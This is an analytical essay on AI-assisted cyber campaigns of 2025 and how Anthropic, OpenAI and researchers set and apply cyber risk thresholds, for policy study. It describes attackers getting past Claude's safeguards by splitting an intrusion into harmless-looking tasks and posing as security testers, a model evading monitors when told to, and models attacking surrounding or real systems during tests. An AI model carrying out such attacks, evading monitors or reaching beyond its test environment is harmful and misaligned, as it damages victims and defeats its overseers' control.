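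Newer models were still failing at longer attacks months after the espionage campaign. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on two connected networks with three known flaws. A few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke into the first machine but got stuck trying to reach the next, and none finished. The researchers also placed vulnerable websites behind up-to-date firewalls. They wrote that no model got past these, but their table lists one success in three for each of three models, including Sonnet 4.5. The overall scores add up only if those successes are counted.

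Models that failed at long attacks in the laboratory succeeded in the field, at least with help, probably in part because the tasks were shorter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Sonnet 4.5 had about an 80 percent chance of completing a hacking task that takes an expert 16 minutes. This is an underestimate, because AISI limited how much text the model could process, but 16 minutes is still far short of 20 hours. The spies' framework broke the work into much shorter jobs, so they had less need of a model that could follow such a long plan.

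A test by the consultancy Booz Allen suggests how much difference such software can make. The company had AI models attack a defended network without supporting software, and scored them using the network's logs rather than the models' own accounts. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. But adding inexpensive supporting software erased the ranking, according to the headline of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) therefore argues that testing a model by itself "materially understates the risk".

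The operators may also have helped with the step that models handled worst. Liu and colleagues' models stalled when they had to move from one machine to the next, and the spies had an approval point at that step.

The attackers could also make up for an unreliable model by moving on to another target, whereas a model that gets stuck in a test fails it.

Anthropic had partly foreseen this, noting in its system card that an unreliable model might be of little use to novices "who need full autonomy" but could still help experts considerably by exploring and testing ideas on its own. The espionage campaign fits that description well. The tests had identified the right weaknesses, but someone who read only the scores would probably have underestimated what experts could do with the model.

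### The ransom demands and severe harm

Neither campaign came close to causing the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI calls severe harm. The extortionist usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, so 17 demands in that range would total between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. A few demands exceeded $500,000, but $200 billion is more than 23,000 times the higher total.

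Ransom demands are a poor measure of harm, however. Some victims may have refused to pay, but every victim had to investigate the break-in, repair its systems, and perhaps notify thousands of people and pay lawyers. Even at $10 million per victim, a high figure for a small church, these costs would total $170 million, less than a thousandth of $200 billion. The figures also leave out non-financial harm, such as the distress of patients whose medical records a criminal has read.

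The extortionist could probably have done more damage. One of the simulated session summaries lists what Claude could have done with its access to a victim, including destroying the backups, encrypting the whole network and altering customers' records. The extortionist stole data instead, which let hospitals and emergency services keep working. If the real summaries were similar, and Claude was not exaggerating, the damage was limited partly by what the extortionist wanted. Another attacker with the same access might have tried to shut a hospital down.

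Nobody has published an estimate of the harm from the espionage campaign. Claude extracted proprietary information from at least one technology company, along with passwords and details of how victims' systems were set up. Much of the damage may have come later, since the group seems to have passed its access to other teams.

### One attacker's damage and the damage at scale

People who think the campaigns crossed a threshold can reply that the relevant measure is the combined harm from many attackers, not these sums. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, made a similar argument about AI and cyberattacks in November 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his warning that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable". Attackers can cause that kind of harm with existing techniques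 if they hit enough neglected targets.

The cost of running the models is unlikely to prevent extortion. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra attack on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800, and a single payment of $75,000 would more than cover them. This calculation uses a 2026 model with its safeguards switched off and ignores the cost of the criminal's own time, but it suggests that extortion could pay even with a very low success rate.

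However, only attacks that would not have happened without the model should count towards severe harm. If the extortionist could have attacked three organisations without Claude in the same time, 14 of the 17 attacks count, and the ransom demands attributable to Claude fall to between about $1 million and $7 million.

The number of victims also can't grow indefinitely, because organisations fix their weaknesses and attackers compete for those that remain. AI speeds up the fixing too. According to Horne, large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But a fix doesn't protect an organisation that never installs it, and the extortionist looked for such organisations.

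Counting victims one by one could also understate the harm. A break-in at one software supplier can expose all of its customers, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed about 200 this way. An attack on a power grid could do more damage than thousands of extortions. Neither campaign in 2025 included anything like that, so predicting such harm from them means assuming that the same methods would work against better-defended targets and that somebody would want to use them there.

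In September 2026 Martin reported no increase in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This rise in the number of attacks supports the prediction that the methods of 2025 would spread, but far more attacks on small organisations could still cause much less than $200 billion in harm.

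## What the cases imply for thresholds applied before release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested them for dangerous abilities and concluded that neither had "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cybersecurity. Four months later, it discovered that spies had used Claude to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies.

### Tests without a pass mark

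For some dangers, Anthropic decided in advance which test scores would cause concern. On one set of AI research tasks, it took a score below 0.6 to rule out the ability to replace a junior researcher, and Opus 4 scored 0.355. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so no score on the cyber tests counted as failing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed this out in July 2025. Reviewers in its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with a high level of detail about its cyber tests but noted "no formal threshold".

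Anthropic used two informal levels. A model at the lower level, ASL-3, could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite attackers do more at once. A model at ASL-4 could substantially help sophisticated state groups or massively scale up their operations.

Some of the scenarios Anthropic feared at ASL-3 closely resemble the 2025 campaigns. In one, a model helped a low-level group attack poorly defended targets. In another, it helped an elite group run many operations in parallel, perhaps with scaffolding designed by experts. But both scenarios involved attacks big enough to cause an economic catastrophe, and neither campaign came close to that. Anthropic also worried about a large increase in small attacks. It estimated that cyberattacks directly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so a model that raised the total by a fifth would add $20 billion to $200 billion.

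Anthropic also ran only some of its cyber tests on Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and gave the lack of a formal threshold as the reason. It skipped the outside testing that British and American government institutes had done on Opus 4. The spies may have used Opus 4.1, though Anthropic had some grounds for treating it as a minor update. It solved 18 of 35 practice challenges, two more than Opus 4.

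The next release is harder to reconcile with the espionage campaign. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after it had discovered the spies. According to the card, feedback from red teamers (people who test a system by attacking it) suggested that the model could not conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Yet by Anthropic's later account, the spies had already automated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work with an older model. Both statements could be true if the red teamers had worse scaffolding than the spies, or if the spies helped Claude more than Anthropic realised.

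### Not crossed, missed, or never there

One explanation is that the tests were right and Claude was below any reasonable threshold. People took part in both campaigns, and the damage was limited. OpenAI's decisions give this explanation some indirect support. In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its new programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not reach High, although it expected models to do so soon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports the same verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex. Both models were newer than the Claude models the spies could have used, so OpenAI would probably not have rated those Claude models High either. But the verdicts could also mean that OpenAI's tests were too demanding.

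Another explanation is that Claude had crossed the threshold and the tests failed to detect it. This explanation fits best with Anthropic's informal ASL-3 level, since the spies were a capable group that used expert-built scaffolding to run operations in parallel. But Anthropic hasn't published the scores from its most realistic test, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained no warning sign or one that the company judged unimportant.

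Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so nobody can cite Claude's release as proof that one failed. Whether the model was dangerous is a separate question, which the lack of a threshold doesn't settle.

### How OpenAI applied its High level

On 10 December 2025, less than a month after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) cites as evidence a rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The announcement doesn't mention either of the campaigns Anthropic had reported.

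Fouad Matin of OpenAI said in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that the company gave this warning because models could now work for long periods. He thought any defended organisation would "pretty easily" catch the brute-force attacks this made possible. If he is right, longer working time alone wouldn't get a model past reasonably hardened targets.

In December, OpenAI also described High differently from its framework. It said a High model could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework requires automation, but a model can assist with an attack even if a person types every command, so human approval points wouldn't matter under the December description. The espionage campaign would probably qualify if it was stealthy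 enough. The extortion campaign is more doubtful, because the description requires complexity and stealth, which the framework doesn't mention.

OpenAI went back to the framework's wording on 5 February 2026, when it first treated a model as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but couldn't rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful and called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

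The system card also explains how OpenAI tests for High. The company studied earlier attacks that had caused severe harm, without naming them, and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack towards a goal, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI has a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

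In practice, High is harder to reach than the framework suggests. The framework requires only one of two kinds of automation, but OpenAI looked for both, plus consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short because it wasn't consistent enough.

The Claude model the spies used was also unreliable and would probably have failed OpenAI's consistency requirement, yet they got useful work out of it. Consistency matters far more to an attacker who leaves a model alone than to one who has ten minutes to review its work. By requiring consistency, OpenAI was testing for a more independent attacker than the one Anthropic had caught.

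The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. It completed 12 of 15 simulated intrusions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It failed the one that required it to avoid setting off too many of a network's alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulated networks did not yet represent hardened targets, which the threshold refers to. The model also completed none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set from the security company Irregular. OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution, so a model no longer had to be shown to be High before the threshold had an effect. It later did the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to get them.

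### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models before long and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

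The restriction was the most drastic step a developer in these cases had taken because of cyber risk, and no threshold required it. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had concluded that catastrophic risks, as the policy defines them, remained low.

Critics could say this shows the policy failed, since it didn't cover the danger that most worried the company. Defenders could answer that the policy covers only catastrophic risks. Either way, the restriction depended on the judgement of the company's managers, who could have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy.

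The restriction was partly due to the model's autonomy, mainly its ability to find and exploit flaws with little human steering. Outside testers also found that it could carry out end-to-end attacks by itself on small company networks with weak security. This result would have been strong evidence under the autonomy level Google DeepMind had dropped the year before. Neither the announcement nor the system card's explanation of the decision cites the campaigns of 2025. By October 2026 Anthropic had replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access for security professionals.

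### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

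OpenAI based its first Critical decision mostly on evidence that Astra could find and exploit flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. This was enough because a model can reach Critical through zero-day exploits alone, so the decision didn't depend on whether Astra could run a whole intrusion.

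OpenAI summarised the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". The framework's own wording, "without human intervention", is stricter. A person who approves three steps intervenes without guiding each one, so the summary would allow the kind of supervision the spies gave Claude.

OpenAI's framework allows models at the Critical level to be released with adequate safeguards, although Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work and relied on refusals and monitoring for everyone else. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's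 monitors when testers told it to.

None of these announcements mentions the campaigns of 2025, but OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face. It had paused some training for two weeks afterwards, and it built a new test from the hardest tasks its agents had faced. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of those tests, and Astra never did. A company may learn more from an incident involving its own models because it has all the records, but Anthropic had the records of the 2025 campaigns and didn't cite them when it restricted Mythos Preview. By then it had more direct evidence of what the new model could do.

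### Stating the human role and the target's defences

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, begins with the two campaigns. It criticises developers for using words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" without defining them, and for not specifying whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert.

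The simplest remedy is to keep the autonomy thresholds and fill in the missing details. For example, a model might reach a threshold if it completes one attack in ten on a fully updated network with multi-factor authentication and staff who respond to alarms. Under this threshold, a person could approve or reject the model's plans but not correct them. To apply it to the espionage campaign, one would need to know how often the operators corrected Claude and how well the victims were defended.

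Precise thresholds also have problems. A model that succeeds in one attack out of 12 would fall below this threshold but be almost as useful to a criminal as one that meets it. Jackson and colleagues object to such yes-or-no cut-offs, and they also think that focusing on well-defended networks could distract developers from more ordinary attacks. The extortionist's attacks are an example. A threshold for hardened targets would not cover a model that could rob hundreds of poorly defended companies, so a developer would need a second threshold for those.

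The tests would also be expensive. Models have already beaten AISI's hardened network, so a developer that specified today's best practice in network defence would have to keep rebuilding its test networks as defences and models improved.

### Measuring uplift instead

A threshold could be based on how much more an attacker can do with a model, regardless of how independently the model works. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The AI company Magic uses a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks as a threshold.

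Under the 2023 draft, much of the argument about Anthropic's percentage would be unnecessary, because even a share of 60 percent would put Claude above the limit. The sceptics would have to show that Claude saved less than half of the spies' labour, counting the time they spent checking its work as part of that labour.

But a good programming agent might also double the productivity of a legitimate security tester. A twofold threshold could therefore cover most new models, and developers would have to restrict ordinary tools or stop taking the threshold seriously. A tenfold threshold would avoid this, but the espionage campaign might or might not have crossed it.

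Uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers who compare each model with earlier AI may come to accept growing danger as normal. If five models in a row each make attackers 1.5 times as productive as the last, none of them doubles productivity, but together they raise it more than sevenfold. A fixed baseline solves this, though testing against it gets harder each year as people forget how to work without AI.

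A developer also cannot easily find out what real attackers would have done without its model. It can give volunteers hacking tasks with and without AI, but volunteers are a poor substitute for spies with months to prepare. In September 2026, Anthropic began describing uplift in its misuse cases by speed, scale and depth (Anthropic, 2026). These are sensible things to look at, but the estimates still depend on investigators' judgement of what the attacker could have done without the model.

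### Putting probabilities on the risk

Jackson and colleagues would replace yes-or-no thresholds with probability estimates. They propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each uncertain fact is a "node" with a probability for every possible answer. Arrows connect facts that influence each other. When new evidence arrives, software updates the probabilities throughout the diagram.

Suppose that after its pre-release tests a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model can run most of an intrusion with light supervision. Then a report like Anthropic's of November 2025 appears. Someone who trusts the report might say that it had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the model had the ability and a 5 percent chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability becomes:

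(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.75

A sceptic who thinks investigators could easily mistake a closely supervised attack for an autonomous one might replace the 5 percent with 30 percent, which gives an answer of 0.33.

The next node might be severe harm within a year, with a probability of 4 percent if the model has the ability and 1 percent if it doesn't. The believer would then estimate the probability of severe harm at 3.25 percent and the sceptic at 2 percent. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 3 percent, the two would disagree about whether it had to act. But they would know that they disagreed only about how likely the model is to have the ability, and that Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how often the operators intervened.

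All the numbers in this example are invented, and a real network would need many more. Jackson and colleagues admit that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that experts often disagree. They would fill gaps with expert opinion, weighted by confidence, and update it as evidence came in. They also warn that the industry may exaggerate threats in its reports to create demand, that somebody has to keep the network current, and that society cannot use a calculation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

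The paper describes the criminal behind the extortion campaign as having "limited technical skills", whereas Anthropic called the same person sophisticated. A network that wrongly classed a skilled attacker as a novice would overestimate how much the model could do for novices, and the error would not be visible in the final percentage.

The paper's worked example is phishing rather than autonomous intrusion, so it is more a research plan than a threshold a developer could adopt now. One of its suggestions would be a good way to test the method, by giving the network only the evidence available before the 2025 campaigns and checking whether it predicts them.

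### Testing with an attacker's scaffolding

If the spies' software made up for many of Claude's weaknesses, developers should test models with similar software. Anthropic had done some of this with Opus 4 before the campaigns. Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex went a little further in one respect, because the testers told the model to continue when it gave up or asked for a hint. This is an easy way to imitate an operator who nudges an agent along, and it shows that testers can cover the middle ground between a model working alone and an expert directing it.

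Testers have to guess what software attackers will build around a model. A determined group may spend months adapting its software to one model, while a developer usually has weeks before a release. Test results also become outdated when someone publishes better scaffolding, so the developer would have to repeat the tests on models it has already released. A developer that builds an effective attack system for testing also has to keep it from being stolen.

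Realistic tests can also do harm themselves, and isolating them becomes more important as the attack software improves. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the company disclosed in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, that its models had hacked three real organisations during tests. The earliest case dated from April. The models had gained access to the internet from systems belonging to Irregular.

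### Letting an incident reopen the decision

A framework could also require a developer to reconsider a model's rating whenever investigators confirm a serious attack that used the model. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to consider the espionage campaign before releasing Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It could still have decided that the model was safe enough, but it would have had to explain why.

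Incidents have changed a formal rating at least once. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That rating concerns what models do against their developer's wishes. Anthropic published no comparable change in a cyber rating after criminals and spies misused Claude in 2025.

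This proposal adds little work, since the developer investigates serious incidents anyway, but it works only after somebody has been attacked. It's of little use for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. It could also discourage companies from looking for misuse or publishing what they find. Companies would have less reason to avoid doing so if credible reports from victims and governments also counted, though victims can rarely tell which model was used against them.

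For these reasons, the rule would work best as a supplement to pre-release tests. It would catch mistakes those tests are bound to make, and it doesn't require anyone to agree in advance on what "end-to-end" means.

### Attacks split into harmless-looking tasks

A threshold reduces risk only if the safeguards it triggers work. The spies got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks and posing as security testers. Suppose a million people ask a model to list the services running on a machine, and 100 of them are criminals. The requests are identical, so a filter that looks at each one separately can either let the criminals through or block 999,900 people with legitimate reasons to ask.

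The difference between legitimate and malicious use shows only when someone looks at the requests together. A customer who examines one company's machines is probably doing legitimate work, but it is much more suspicious to do so at 30 unrelated organisations, then test passwords and sort through databases. To see that pattern, the developer has to know that the requests belong together, and the spies had spread theirs over many accounts.

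OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, writing that it is best to assess advanced cyber risk by operations or campaigns "rather than discrete actions". OpenAI tracks each account's behaviour over time and requires heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. For Astra, it extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations.

These measures have drawbacks for honest customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. Linking accounts also means collecting more information about the people who use them.

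Refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a developer could stop another espionage campaign. A model that refuses 91.5 percent of openly forbidden requests might still carry out every harmless-looking step of an attack. To test the developer's defenses, testers would have to attempt a whole campaign over several accounts and measure how far they got before the developer noticed.
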